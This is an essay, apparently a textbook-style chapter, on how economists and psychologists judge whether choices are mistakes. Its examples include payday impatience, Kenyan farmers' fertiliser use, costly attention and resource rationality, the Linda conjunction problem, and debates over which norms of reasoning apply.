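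The comparison between money and work is the main evidence that lack of cash caused the difference. An immediate payment can help someone buy food before payday, but finishing a survey early can't. If people had become generally more impulsive, they should also have postponed more work. Carvalho and colleagues found the payday effect on choices about money only among people without a credit card, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Tests of attention, memory and reasoning showed no decline before payday.

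Other researchers believe that a shortage of money also affects how people think. Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday*, argue that juggling small sums takes up more of poor people's mental capacity as payday approaches. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* describes a laboratory experiment intended to separate impatience from the need to pay for necessities, and concludes that a loss of income itself makes people discount the future more.

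Lack of cash alone also does not easily explain a result in *Patience Across Payday* (Dykstra, 2024). Dykstra offered 1,229 people an arrangement that would commit them to a patient choice. Those asked eight days before payday were 34% more likely to accept than those asked the day after it. Someone who merely needs cash has less reason than usual to accept. People who do accept may worry about their own impatience, in which case being short of money strengthens that worry. Both explanations could be true, since people can need money urgently and distrust themselves with it.

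### Farmers who don't buy fertiliser

*Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2010) found that many farmers in western Kenya were passing up a profitable investment. In trials on farmers' own land, applying half a teaspoon of fertiliser to each maize plant after the seeds had germinated earned between 52% and 85% a year after labour costs. Yet only 40% of the farmers in the sample had ever used fertiliser. In an earlier survey, fewer than 2% had called it unprofitable, while 79% had said they didn't have enough money. That reason is puzzling, because farmers have some money after each harvest and can buy as little as a kilogram of fertiliser at a time.

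A second half-teaspoon of fertiliser cost about 20 dollars an acre but added maize worth only about 12. The agriculture ministry recommended using hybrid seed and applying fertiliser at both planting and top dressing, but this combination brought low or even negative returns. A farmer could therefore be right to reject the ministry's advice but wrong to use no fertiliser at all.

Duflo and colleagues attribute the low use of fertiliser to procrastination. After the harvest, a farmer who intends to use fertiliser puts off going to the shop because the trip is a nuisance. She overestimates the chance that she will still be willing to spend the money when planting begins, and by then she has often spent it on something else. Among farmers who had taken part in demonstration plots, 98% said they would use fertiliser the next season, but only 36% did. On this account, the farmer knows enough about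 fertiliser but wrongly predicts her own behaviour.

If this is right, a small incentive should work best just after harvest, when it only has to make up for the nuisance of the trip. Months later, a farmer would have to give up something else she wants to buy. Duflo and colleagues tested this prediction in a randomised experiment with a charity. About a quarter of the comparison group used fertiliser. Free delivery raised use by 17 to 18 percentage points when offered just after harvest, and by 9 to 10 points when offered two to four months later. Adding a 50% discount to the late delivery brought the increase to 13 to 14 points.

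Free delivery saved farmers a walk of about half an hour to the shop and back. At local wages, that time was worth less than 5% of what the average buyer spent on fertiliser. Such a small saving shouldn't matter much in any season to a farmer who carries out her plans. But the evidence on timing is not conclusive, because a gap as large as the one between early and late free delivery would appear by chance about 8% of the time if timing made no difference.

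Another group's choices are better evidence that some farmers knew they had trouble holding on to money. Before the harvest, Duflo and colleagues let these farmers choose when they would be offered free delivery, and 44% asked for the offer straight after harvest. A farmer who trusts herself to buy later would normally prefer to keep the money available in the meantime, so asking for an early visit makes more sense for someone who expects to spend it. The farmers had no harvest money yet when they chose, so the choice was not an impulse brought on by having cash.

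The procrastination model predicts that 35% of the farmers who could choose the timing would use fertiliser, but 47% did. It also classifies about 17% of farmers as always impatient, though Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that these farmers may instead have land on which fertiliser doesn't work.

Suri (2011), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, puts much more weight on such differences between farms. Suri studies hybrid maize, which yields more than other maize but keeps that advantage only if farmers buy new seed each season. About 90% of the households had planted it at some time, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why some were not using it. In the working-paper version, Suri (2009) estimates that hybrid maize raised yields by 60% on average, but by close to nothing on many farms and by about 150% on a few.

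The farmers with the most to gain from hybrid maize did not plant it. They lived far from the shops that sold seed and fertiliser, and Suri argues that the cost of getting supplies cancelled out most of the benefit. A larger group with smaller but still high returns planted it every season, while farmers who gained almost nothing planted it in some seasons and not in others. Suri therefore sees most of the decisions as rational.

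Nobody observes what a farmer who never plants hybrid maize would have harvested from it, so Suri estimates this with a statistical model. The model separates a farmer's general productivity, which raises yields from any seed by the same proportion, from a particular advantage with hybrids. The estimates are reliable only if general productivity does not affect which seed a farmer chooses. Suzuki (2024), in *Revisiting Correlated Random Coefficient Model in Technology Adoption*, shows that this condition fails when one seed costs more to use than the other. For example, suppose hybrid seed raises every harvest by 20% and costs an extra 15 dollars. A farmer with a harvest worth 100 dollars gains 20 dollars and should buy it, while one with a harvest worth 50 dollars gains only 10 and shouldn't. The more productive farmer chooses the hybrid even though the percentage gain is the same for both.

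Suzuki applied Suri's method to 1,000 simulated datasets in which farmers chose in this way. The method gave accurate average returns for farmers who switched seeds, but biased ones for those who always or never used the hybrid, who include Suri's most striking group. This makes the estimate of 150% much less certain, and with it the claim that high returns and high costs roughly balance. It does not imply that the farmers in that group chose badly, since every farmer in the simulations maximises profit.

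Farmers may also have reason to doubt what the shops sell. Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, bought fertiliser and hybrid seed in Ugandan markets and tested them. On average, the fertiliser lacked 30% of the nutrient it should have contained, and they estimated that less than half of the seed was authentic. Returns on these products were low, but would have been high had they been genuine. A researcher who supplies good fertiliser can therefore find it profitable on a farm whose owner is right not to buy the fertiliser sold locally.

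*Misperceived Quality* (Michelson, Fairbairn and colleagues, 2021) reports the reverse in a region of Tanzania, where the fertiliser on sale met the standards but farmers still believed it was bad. Refusing to buy was a sensible response to the market in Uganda, but in Tanzania it was a mistake based on a false belief about quality. Only testing the fertiliser could distinguish the two cases, because distrustful farmers behave the same way in both.

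The explanations can all be true at once, since a farmer can live far from a shop, distrust its products and put off going there. They also concern different products and places. The free deliveries in Kenya may have eased doubts about quality as well as saving a trip, but they should have done both at any time of year. So distance and distrust can't easily explain why an early delivery would work better than a late one.

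### What pharmacists buy for a headache

Many shoppers pay extra for a well-known headache remedy when a store brand has the same active ingredient in the same dose. They may prefer the brand, or they may not know that the pills are equivalent. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, looked at what well-informed people buy for themselves. Pharmacists chose national brands over store brands 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer.

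This method uses pharmacists as a benchmark, assuming that other shoppers want the same things from a headache pill and would buy the same products if they knew as much. If so, 17 of the 26 percentage points, or about two thirds of the average consumer's choices of national brands, come from a lack of knowledge. The other 9 points could reflect a taste for the brand, or occasions when the store brand was out of stock.

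The assumption may be wrong, because pharmacists can differ from other shoppers in more than knowledge. Researchers can compare people with similar incomes and education, but they can't see whether people who become pharmacists also care less about brands. Knowledge may also change how well the product works. If patients get more pain relief from a familiar package because they expect to, they get something for the extra money that a pharmacist would not.

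Comparing several kinds of experts and products helps show whether experts' choices reflect knowledge or thrift. If pharmacists avoid branded health products merely because they are thrifty, they should also avoid brands of goods they have no special knowledge of. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that the share of spending on staples such as salt and sugar that went to national brands was 12 percentage points lower for chefs, who are experts in food, than for similar people in other jobs. Across hundreds of product categories, they concluded that mistakes explain a sizeable part of the extra people pay for branded health products, but much less of the extra they pay for most branded food and drink. Taste remains a good explanation for most food and drink choices.

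### Health plans that cost more in every case

An observer doesn't need an expert for comparison when one option is what economists call dominated, meaning it is worse whatever happens. Suppose two health plans cover the same care, but the first has a deductible 500 dollars lower and a premium 600 dollars higher. With the first plan, an employee with no medical bills ends the year 600 dollars worse off, and one with very large bills 100 dollars worse off. The right deductible in the Dutch example depended on a person's health and dislike of risk, but neither can justify choosing the first plan here.

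Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied 23,894 employees of a US firm whose health plans differed only in their premiums and in how much of the medical costs employees paid themselves. Nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated by one with a high deductible, but most employees chose a dominated plan, and their extra spending equalled 24% of their premiums. Low-income employees chose dominated plans more often, and most people did not switch to a better plan the following year.

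Even here, an observer could have overlooked the timing of payments. Employees usually pay premiums in small amounts from each pay cheque, while a deductible can fall due all at once. Someone with no savings and no credit might reasonably pay 600 dollars over a year to avoid a sudden bill for 500, so the first plan would not be dominated for that person. The higher rate of dominated choices among low-income employees is consistent with this explanation.

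But anyone with such a reason should still want the low deductible after understanding what both plans cost. Bhargava and colleagues checked this with a series of hypothetical choices. They found that employees chose dominated plans mainly because they didn't understand how health insurance works, rather than because they had an informed wish to avoid high deductibles or because the menu was long.

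## Can it be rational to decide on poor information?

Employees who don't understand health insurance could learn how it works, but that takes time and effort, as does comparing prices or checking a sum. It can therefore be rational to decide before ruling out every error, and the right point to stop can differ from person to person.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 10% chance that an ink cartridge won't fit her printer, in which case she loses 20 dollars. Going home to check the model number would take time worth 5 dollars to her. If she doesn't check, she expects to lose 0.1 × 20 = 2 dollars, so she should buy the cartridge without checking. A company buyer faces the same 10% chance on an order where a wrong choice costs 2,000 dollars. The expected loss is 200 dollars, so the buyer should spend the 5 dollars. A check that always catches the error is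 worthwhile when

pL > c

where p is the probability of a wrong choice, L is the loss it causes and c is the cost of checking. Here the check pays for itself if L exceeds 50 dollars. Researchers who study how people and machines control their own thinking call the net benefit the value of computation, which *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberation. It is −3 dollars for the shopper and 195 for the company buyer.

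The shopper will buy the wrong cartridge one time in ten, and the company buyer never will. Each wrong purchase is an error of information, but the difference in how often they go wrong is structural, because each would be right to do what the other does if they changed places. An observer who sees only the shopper's wrong purchases can't tell whether she is careless or has correctly judged that checking isn't worth the cost. The same reasoning applies to thinking. If she had the model number but working out which cartridge fits took effort worth 5 dollars to her, skipping that work could be improvable without being a mistake.

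### Paying for attention

Economists call the best use of costly attention rational inattention. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, treated a person as a communication channel with limited capacity, so that actions can depend on observations only through what the channel can carry. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, write the problem as choosing how often to take each action a in each state of the world ω, so as to maximise

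Σ P(a, ω) u(a, ω), subject to Σ P(a, ω) log [P(a, ω) / (P(a)P(ω))] ≤ C

P(a, ω) is the probability that the state is ω and the person takes action a, and C is the capacity. The sum on the left of the constraint is the mutual information between action and state, which measures how closely the person's actions track the state. With two equally likely states, someone who guesses at random needs no information, someone who is right 75% of the time needs about 0.19 bits, and someone who is always right needs 1 bit. Going from 75% to 100% accuracy therefore takes about four times as much capacity as going from 50% to 75%.

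In other versions of the theory, people can pay for more attention. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, ask whether apparent mistakes reflect irrationality or a sensible trade-off between the cost of information and the benefit of learning. In such models, a person chooses the information Q that maximises

G(Q) − K(Q)

where G is the expected utility of acting as well as possible on that information and K is its cost. Suppose that K charges a fixed price λ per unit of mutual information, measured with natural logarithms. If a right answer pays r and a wrong one nothing, the best accuracy with two equally likely states is

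1/(1 + e^(−r/λ))

When λ is 10 dollars, a person should be right 73% of the time for a reward of 10 dollars, 88% for 20 and 95% for 30.

Someone who follows this formula will sometimes choose differently on two occasions even though her objectives and circumstances are the same. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) shows that this randomness follows from the cost of information. Under fairly simple assumptions, it takes the logit form that economists often use to model household choices. Inconsistent choices alone are therefore weak evidence of irrationality.

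### Choosing a program instead of an action

A chess computer that searched every line of play would find the best move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on time. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore proposed judging the program instead of the move. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

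where V is the average result of running program l on machine M in the environments E. By definition, some program can meet this standard. The best program depends on the machine, so two computers with different amounts of memory may play different moves in the same position and both be bounded optimal. The difference between their moves is then structural.

Deadlines matter as much as memory. A mail-sorting machine might have two ways of reading an address, one that takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5 on average, and another that takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 10 seconds, the machine should use the slower method. But if the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within the 10 seconds, and an unfinished reading earns nothing, the slower method earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average and the faster one earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The machine should then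 use the faster method, even though it is less accurate.

The psychologists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. A resource-rational person uses the mental shortcut, or heuristic, h that maximises

E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

among those the human brain can carry out. The cost covers the time and mental resources that the person could have used for something else. For example, someone who wants to win at least 5 dollars might look through a list of seven gambles and take the second, because its payoffs all lie between 5.50 and 9.75. One of the other five may be better, but she saves the trouble of reading them. Older economic models of search counted the cost of collecting facts, such as visits to shops. Lieder and Griffiths also count the cost of thinking about facts that a person already has.

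### Voters who don't study the candidates

The economist Anthony Downs applied a similar calculation to elections in his 1957 book *An Economic Theory of Democracy*. Suppose the better candidate's victory is worth 1,000 dollars to a voter, and her vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the result. Even if studying the candidates would turn a wrong vote into a right one, the expected benefit to her is a hundredth of a cent. With ten times as much at stake, it would still be only a tenth of a cent. OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections* quotes Downs's conclusion that for many citizens, rational behaviour probably "excludes any investment whatever in political information per se". Political scientists call this rational ignorance.

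Downs pointed out that a voter enjoys the benefits of a well-informed electorate whether or not she is informed herself. Everyone therefore has a reason to leave the work of becoming informed to others. He concluded that elections do not reflect what the voters would want if they knew more. But a large electorate can choose much more reliably than its individual members. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of picking the better candidate, the majority will pick that candidate about 98% of the time. This result doesn't hold if many voters share the same false belief.

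The argument also depends on what voters care about. If 10 million people would each gain 1,000 dollars and the voter values their gains as much as her own, the expected benefit of her vote rises to 1,000 dollars, and an evening of reading is easy to justify. Selfish voters who followed Downs's calculation would skip the reading and usually not vote either. Larcinese notes in *Redistribution with Rationally Informed Voters* that many people vote and that newspapers carry political news, which the theory can explain only as a matter of taste.

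### Do errors shrink when the stakes rise?

If people make an error because little depends on it, they should make it less often when more depends on it. If instead their capacity for attention is fixed, changing only the reward for a right answer should not affect accuracy, because they were already using all the attention they had.

In an experiment by Dean and Neligh, participants saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A right answer earned between 5 and 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning a cash prize. Accuracy rose from 67% for 5 points to 71% for 40 and 75% for 95. Caplin and colleagues use these results to reject the idea that people have a fixed capacity for attention. Participants who had looked as carefully for 5 points as they did for 40 would have earned 0.2 points more on average, so they weren't using their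 full capacity. That makes sense if avoiding the extra effort was worth more than 0.2 points to them. They did make the effort when it earned them 1.6 points, so avoiding it must have been worth less than that.

Caplin and colleagues also reject a fixed capacity in tasks where people estimated the number of dots on a screen or picked out the most common shape. But when people judged the size of an angle, accuracy did not clearly depend on the reward.

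Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested far larger stakes on problems that require reasoning. They recruited 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus. They then answered two on a different topic, one of which was picked at random to earn a bonus if answered correctly. The bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings (about 1.30 dollars) in some sessions and 13,000 shillings in others. The larger sum was more than the median participant's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

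The questions covered four well-known biases:

- **Base-rate neglect.** Of women screened, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without. A woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most people give a much higher figure.
- **Failure to think through possibilities.** A friend claims that all his cards with an even number on one side are green on the other. To test this, one should turn over the even card and the brown card, but many people turn over the green one.
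- **Trusting a first intuition.** In the Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but the answer that comes to mind is 10.
- **Anchoring.** Students compared a quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, with an arbitrary number and then estimated it. Their estimates stayed too close to the number.

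Enke and colleagues also gave easier versions of the first two problems, using counts of women instead of percentages in the first and a bar's age limit instead of coloured cards in the second.

Students spent 39% longer on each question with the large bonus than with the small one. The small bonus made almost no difference to their time compared with no bonus at all. Accuracy changed much less:

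| Task | Right answers, small bonus | Change with large bonus (percentage points) | Largest gain within the 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, percentages | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, counts | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Cards, age limit | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant, and anchoring was about as strong as before. When Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and students to forecast the results, they predicted on average that performance would improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. It is unlikely that students improved so little because they doubted the large bonus, since they worked longer for it and about two thirds of answers to a later question about bonuses gave the exact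 amount.

Low stakes therefore explain few of these errors. Enke and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that such biases arise because people rationally save effort. They single out a model of anchoring by Lieder and others, which predicts that the bias weakens as rewards grow.

### Effort and capacity

Defenders of these theories can reply that a bonus makes people try harder but doesn't make them more able. A student who has never learned how to combine a base rate with a test result may not discover the method in an extra two minutes. Among students with the same bonus, those who spent another minute on a problem were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, by contrast, anyone who doubts the first answer can check it by adding the prices. A 10-shilling ball and a 110-shilling bat cost 120 shillings together.

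This reply explains why the errors persisted, but they are still errors of analysis, because the base-rate and card problems contained all the facts needed to solve them. On this account, stakes could still matter outside the laboratory, because someone with a month's income at risk and a week to decide could take lessons or ask an expert. The students could not do either in a session of about an hour.

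The students' choice of how long to think is harder to defend. If another minute really added one percentage point, it was worth 65 shillings on average with the large bonus. At that rate, about three hours of thinking would earn a month's income. Yet students spent only 72 seconds longer per question, and nobody used the full 100 minutes available. The correlation may overstate the benefit of more time, particularly for students who were already stuck. Enke and colleagues can't tell whether the students found thinking unpleasant, expected it not to help, or were already sure of their answers, though their confidence hardly changed with the bonus.

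People can also seem to lack an ability when they are saving effort. Earlier experiments, in which people picked out the dominant colour in a display, had suggested that the brain uses much less detail in making decisions than the senses supply. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) describes experiments in which success depended increasingly on using that detail and shortcuts became less effective. In the initial design, models that assumed simple mental representations fitted people's choices about as well as models that assumed complex ones. The more demanding design gave evidence that people could use a complex representation, such as a full distribution of what they had seen. In the original task, they could do reasonably well without full attention and had little reason to do more during a long, repetitive session.

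### Deciding how much to think

The shopper with the ink cartridge also has to decide whether to check it. She needs to estimate the chance of a wrong choice, but she might first ask whether the estimate is worth making, and then whether that question is worth her time. The regress problem is that she can never start if she must justify every bit of thinking with more thinking. Russell and Subramanian add that finding the best way to think about a problem is often harder than solving it.

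Their solution is to have a designer compare whole programs in advance, so that the agent only has to run the best one. For people, Lieder and Griffiths argue, evolution, childhood development and learning have usually done the designer's work. The shopper might follow a rule of checking any purchase over 50 dollars. She will then skip the check on a 40-dollar part that is as likely as not to be wrong, even though the expected loss is 20 dollars and the check costs 5 dollars. The rule may still be the best one for her if such cases are rare and estimating the odds every time would take more effort than it is worth.

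An outside observer can therefore judge a rule despite the regress, but whether people acquire good rules remains open. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that evolution and learning also have limits, so people may need heuristics for choosing heuristics. They write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

*Choosing Complexity* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people choose the difficulty of their own work. Participants chose between a simpler and a more complex task, and a statistical model estimated each person's chance of success at both. About 75% of choices had the higher expected payoff. In the rest, people chose the complex task when the simpler one would have paid more on average. A rough but unbiased rule should produce errors in both directions, so this pattern suggests a systematic misjudgment.

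People can also think for too long. Lieder and Griffiths report that in experiments where people earn points for a series of quick visual judgments, they gather more evidence before each answer than would maximize their points per second.

### Can a suitable cost justify anything?

Someone who picks the harder task may enjoy a challenge, and someone who answers slowly may hate being wrong. An observer who is free to assume any such preference can make any single choice look optimal. Suppose Bram keeps his low deductible because he ignores the probabilities. If he has a 0.9 chance of a cheap year, the high deductible would save him 200 euros a year on average. An observer can still call his choice rational by assuming he would pay 300 euros to avoid the calculation.

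Lieder and Griffiths's method carries this risk because researchers whose model fails revise their assumptions about mental operations and the resources they use, and try again. To limit that freedom, Lieder and Griffiths want researchers to base the assumptions on independent evidence about the mind. They also present resource rationality as a way to build models of thinking, not as a new standard for judging people.

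An observer has less freedom when the same person makes several choices. Suppose someone reaches accuracy a₁ when a right answer pays r₁, and a₂ when it pays r₂. Let the costs of reaching these accuracies, K₁ and K₂, be any numbers at all, as long as they don't depend on the reward. If both choices are optimal, then

r₁a₁ − K₁ ≥ r₁a₂ − K₂

r₂a₂ − K₂ ≥ r₂a₁ − K₁

Adding the two lines removes the costs and leaves

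(r₂ − r₁)(a₂ − a₁) ≥ 0

The theory implies that accuracy will not fall when the reward rises, whatever the cost of information. This is a simple case of a test that Caplin and Dean developed. A fall in accuracy would count against the theory, but the test is easy to pass. Even the Nairobi results are compatible with the theory, because the small falls in accuracy on two tasks could be due to chance.

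Assuming a specific cost function gives a much stricter test. If every unit of information has the same cost, λ, then 67% accuracy for a reward of 5 points in the ball experiment implies that λ is about 7 points. The formula then predicts almost perfect accuracy for a reward of 95 points, but participants reached only 75%. These figures are averages, and a group whose members have very different costs can respond less to rewards than the formula predicts for a typical member. If such differences don't explain the gap, the cost of accuracy must rise more steeply than the formula assumes. A researcher can choose a steeper function to fit these results, but then needs a new task to test it.

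The effort of thinking is a better explanation when someone has measured it separately. An experimenter could offer Bram money to do the deductible calculation and find the lowest payment he accepts. If he will do it for 5 euros, avoiding that effort can't justify giving up 200 euros.

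## Who sets the standard for a mistake?

An experimenter who pays Bram to do the deductible calculation assumes that the calculation is the right way to choose. This means describing the problem as a gamble that leaves him 250 euros better or worse off, and accepting a norm, a rule for what counts as a good answer, such as taking the option with the highest expected utility. Bram could dispute the description by saying that he was really deciding whether to risk an 875-euro bill in a single month, or dispute the norm by saying that he sees no reason to care about averages. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about when such replies are good reasons rather than excuses.

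### The Linda problem

Much of the argument has concerned a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants rank eight statements about her from most to least probable. One is that Linda is a bank teller, and another is that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that 85% of participants ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller.

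That ranking breaks the conjunction rule of probability theory:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If 20 of every 1,000 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, at most 20 can be feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a typical case, and that Linda seems more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

The ranking is an error only if participants understood the statements as the experimenters meant them and if the conjunction rule is the right standard for the question. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

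### Four defences

*Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000) examines four ways to explain a wrong answer without concluding that people are systematically irrational. The participant may have had a lapse of attention or memory. The problem may require more computing capacity than the participant has. The experimenter may be applying the wrong norm. Or the participant may have understood the task differently and given a good answer to another question.

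Kahneman joked that defenders of human rationality could always plead "temporary insanity, a difficult childhood, entrapment, or judicial mistakes". If one of these defences is always available, no answer can count as a mistake. Stanovich and West therefore looked for evidence of which defence fits which task. They gave university students many of the classic problems and compared their answers with their scores on the SAT, a US college admission test used here as a measure of cognitive ability.

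Scores on several of the tasks had correlations of 0.25 to 0.40 with each other. Momentary lapses therefore explain little of the wrong answers, because if they were the only cause, a mistake on one problem would not help predict a person's answer to the next.

Limited capacity explains more of the departures from the textbook answers. Students with higher SAT scores did better on most tasks, and SAT scores had a correlation of 0.55 with a combined score for seven of them. But on every task, some students with below-average SAT scores gave the textbook answer, so most of those who gave a different answer probably had enough capacity to find it.

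Stanovich and West tested the other two defences using an idea from a 1974 paper by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky. If people who understand a problem better are more likely to accept an answer, that is some evidence that the answer is right. If they are equally or less likely to accept it, the experimenter may have the wrong norm or may have overlooked a sensible reading of the task.

| Task | Link between SAT scores and the textbook answer |
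|---|---|
| Accepting a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, such as that whales walk | Positive (correlation 0.41 to 0.47) |
| Linda | Positive (82 points higher on average) |
| Card problem about travel destinations | Positive (83 points higher) |
| Card problem about a legal drinking age | Positive but smaller (36 points higher) |
| Judging a decision without being swayed by its result | Weakly positive (correlation 0.17) |
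| Avoiding overconfidence about one's own knowledge | Negligible |
| Chance of a rare disease after a positive test | Negative |

The Linda result counts against the defence that participants understood the task differently. On that account, they took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean she is a bank teller but not a feminist, because the other statement mentions feminism. The feminist bank teller is then the better answer if more than half of the bank tellers who fit Linda's description are feminists. If this reading reflects skill at understanding what people mean, the most able students should adopt it at least as often as the rest. But the 29 students who followed the conjunction rule had higher SAT scores than the 121 who broke it.

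Stanovich and West found the same pattern in a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Many people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same two plans are described in terms of deaths, they prefer a two-thirds chance that all 600 die to 400 dying for certain. One defence of these choices is that people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. However, most of the students chose consistently, and they had higher SAT scores than the others.

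### Able people can share a mistake

The rare-disease problem shows the danger of relying on SAT scores to decide which answer is correct. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Students estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the disease. The textbook answer is about 2%. Stanovich and West found that students who answered above 90% had higher SAT scores than those who answered below 10%. They took this as a sign that the textbook norm might be wrong for such problems, or that other norms might be equally suitable.

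But counting people supports the textbook answer. Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 who don't have it. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is therefore about 1 in 51, or 2%. A student who answers 95% will be wrong about nearly everyone who tests positive, whatever their SAT score. Stanovich and West also found that the students who gave low figures used statistics less in other problems, so some of them may have reached the right answer by poor reasoning.

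Training does not always prevent a shared mistake. Rysiew (2008) reports in *Rationality Disputes* that 89% of undergraduates with no background in statistics, and 85% of graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business school, ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller" alone. A positive correlation with ability can also mislead, because students who do well on tests may be more familiar with textbook rules. These correlations are useful clues, but support for a norm has to come from an argument, such as one based on counting the people who test positive.

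### Are people basically rational?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, that experiments could not show people to be fundamentally irrational. In his view, norms of reasoning get their authority from human intuition alone. We test a proposed rule against our intuitions about particular inferences and adjust both until they fit, a state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Linguists similarly work out a language's grammar from its speakers' judgments, and when a speaker garbles a sentence, they don't conclude that she doesn't know the language. Cohen thought that people who get the Linda problem wrong likewise have a sound underlying ability to reason but have failed to apply it this time. If they see their mistake once they count the women, this suggests that they had the ability all along.

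Rysiew describes two problems with this argument. The first is that many people believe a fair coin is more likely to land heads after five tails in a row. If they still believe this after thinking it over, it would be a correct principle by Cohen's method. The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett therefore gave more weight to the considered judgments of experts. The second problem is that recognising a mistake doesn't prove that a person knew the rule beforehand, since she may have just learned it.

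Tversky and Kahneman can accept that people can learn the rule and still claim that intuitive judgment departs from it in a predictable direction. They also tested whether people had simply misunderstood the statement. When they reworded it to make clear that the bank teller might or might not be a feminist, the error rate fell from 85% to 57%. The unclear wording may therefore have caused about a third of the errors, but most remained.

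Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* describes another version in which each of 86 participants saw only one of the two statements, along with four others. Nothing therefore suggested that "bank teller" meant a bank teller who was not a feminist. The feminist bank teller still had an average rank of 3.3, compared with 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 is the most probable.

The error is also easier to correct than the original figures suggest. *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) found that the error was significantly less common when participants received a small reward for a right answer, and much less common still when they could discuss the problem, particularly in groups of three. This fits the view that people accept the conjunction rule as a standard once they notice it applies, and suggests that the mistake may matter less where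 people have time to consult others.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer questions the norm itself. He points out that mathematicians once revised their theories when they conflicted with the judgment of reasonable people. One such revision, Bernoulli's logarithm, explained why nobody would pay a huge sum for a gamble with an infinite average payout. Gigerenzer also notes that on some interpretations, probability applies only to repeated events and not to one particular woman. When experimenters ask how many women out of a group like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer people break the rule. This could be because "how many" is clearer than "how probable" or because counting makes the rule easier to see, and the improvement alone doesn't show which.

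Gigerenzer argues more broadly that a rule of thumb should be judged by how well it works in the environment where people use it. If food appears at one patch 70% of the time and at another 30% of the time, an animal that always goes to the first patch finds food 70% of the time. One that divides its visits 70 to 30 finds it only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Rats and people often divide their choices this way. Gigerenzer showed that the habit can still survive natural selection, for example because an animal that sometimes visits the poorer patch meets fewer rivals there.

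Stanovich and West reply that a habit can help genes spread without serving the person's own goals. Someone who plays the same game alone for money has no rivals to avoid, and she earns less by dividing her choices. Fit to the environment is still a norm, and an observer who applies it has to say which environment counts and whose goals the habit should serve.

### The last apple

A dispute like the one over what participants thought "bank teller" meant also arises for choices. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, considers a guest who is offered the last apple in a bowl and politely takes nothing, but would have taken one if the bowl had held two. Many theories of choice rule out this pattern because removing the second apple should not reverse her preference for an apple over nothing.

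An added option can also provide information. In an example from the decision theorists Luce and Raiffa, a customer orders chicken when a restaurant offers only chicken and steak. When the menu also has frog's legs, he orders steak, because he takes the frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen. He violates the same condition as the guest, but because of what he has learned rather than manners. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

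The guest's choices are consistent if we describe her options more fully. Taking the last apple differs from taking an apple and leaving another, so she never reversed a preference between the same two things. But, as with the swap test, if we could redescribe options without limit, any pattern of choice would count as consistent.

The philosopher John Broome illustrates this danger with a man called Maurice, as Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but he also prefers mountaineering to staying at home. He defends this apparent circle by saying that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. If staying at home is a different outcome in each case, he can consistently rank a quiet stay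 at home first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and a cowardly stay at home last.

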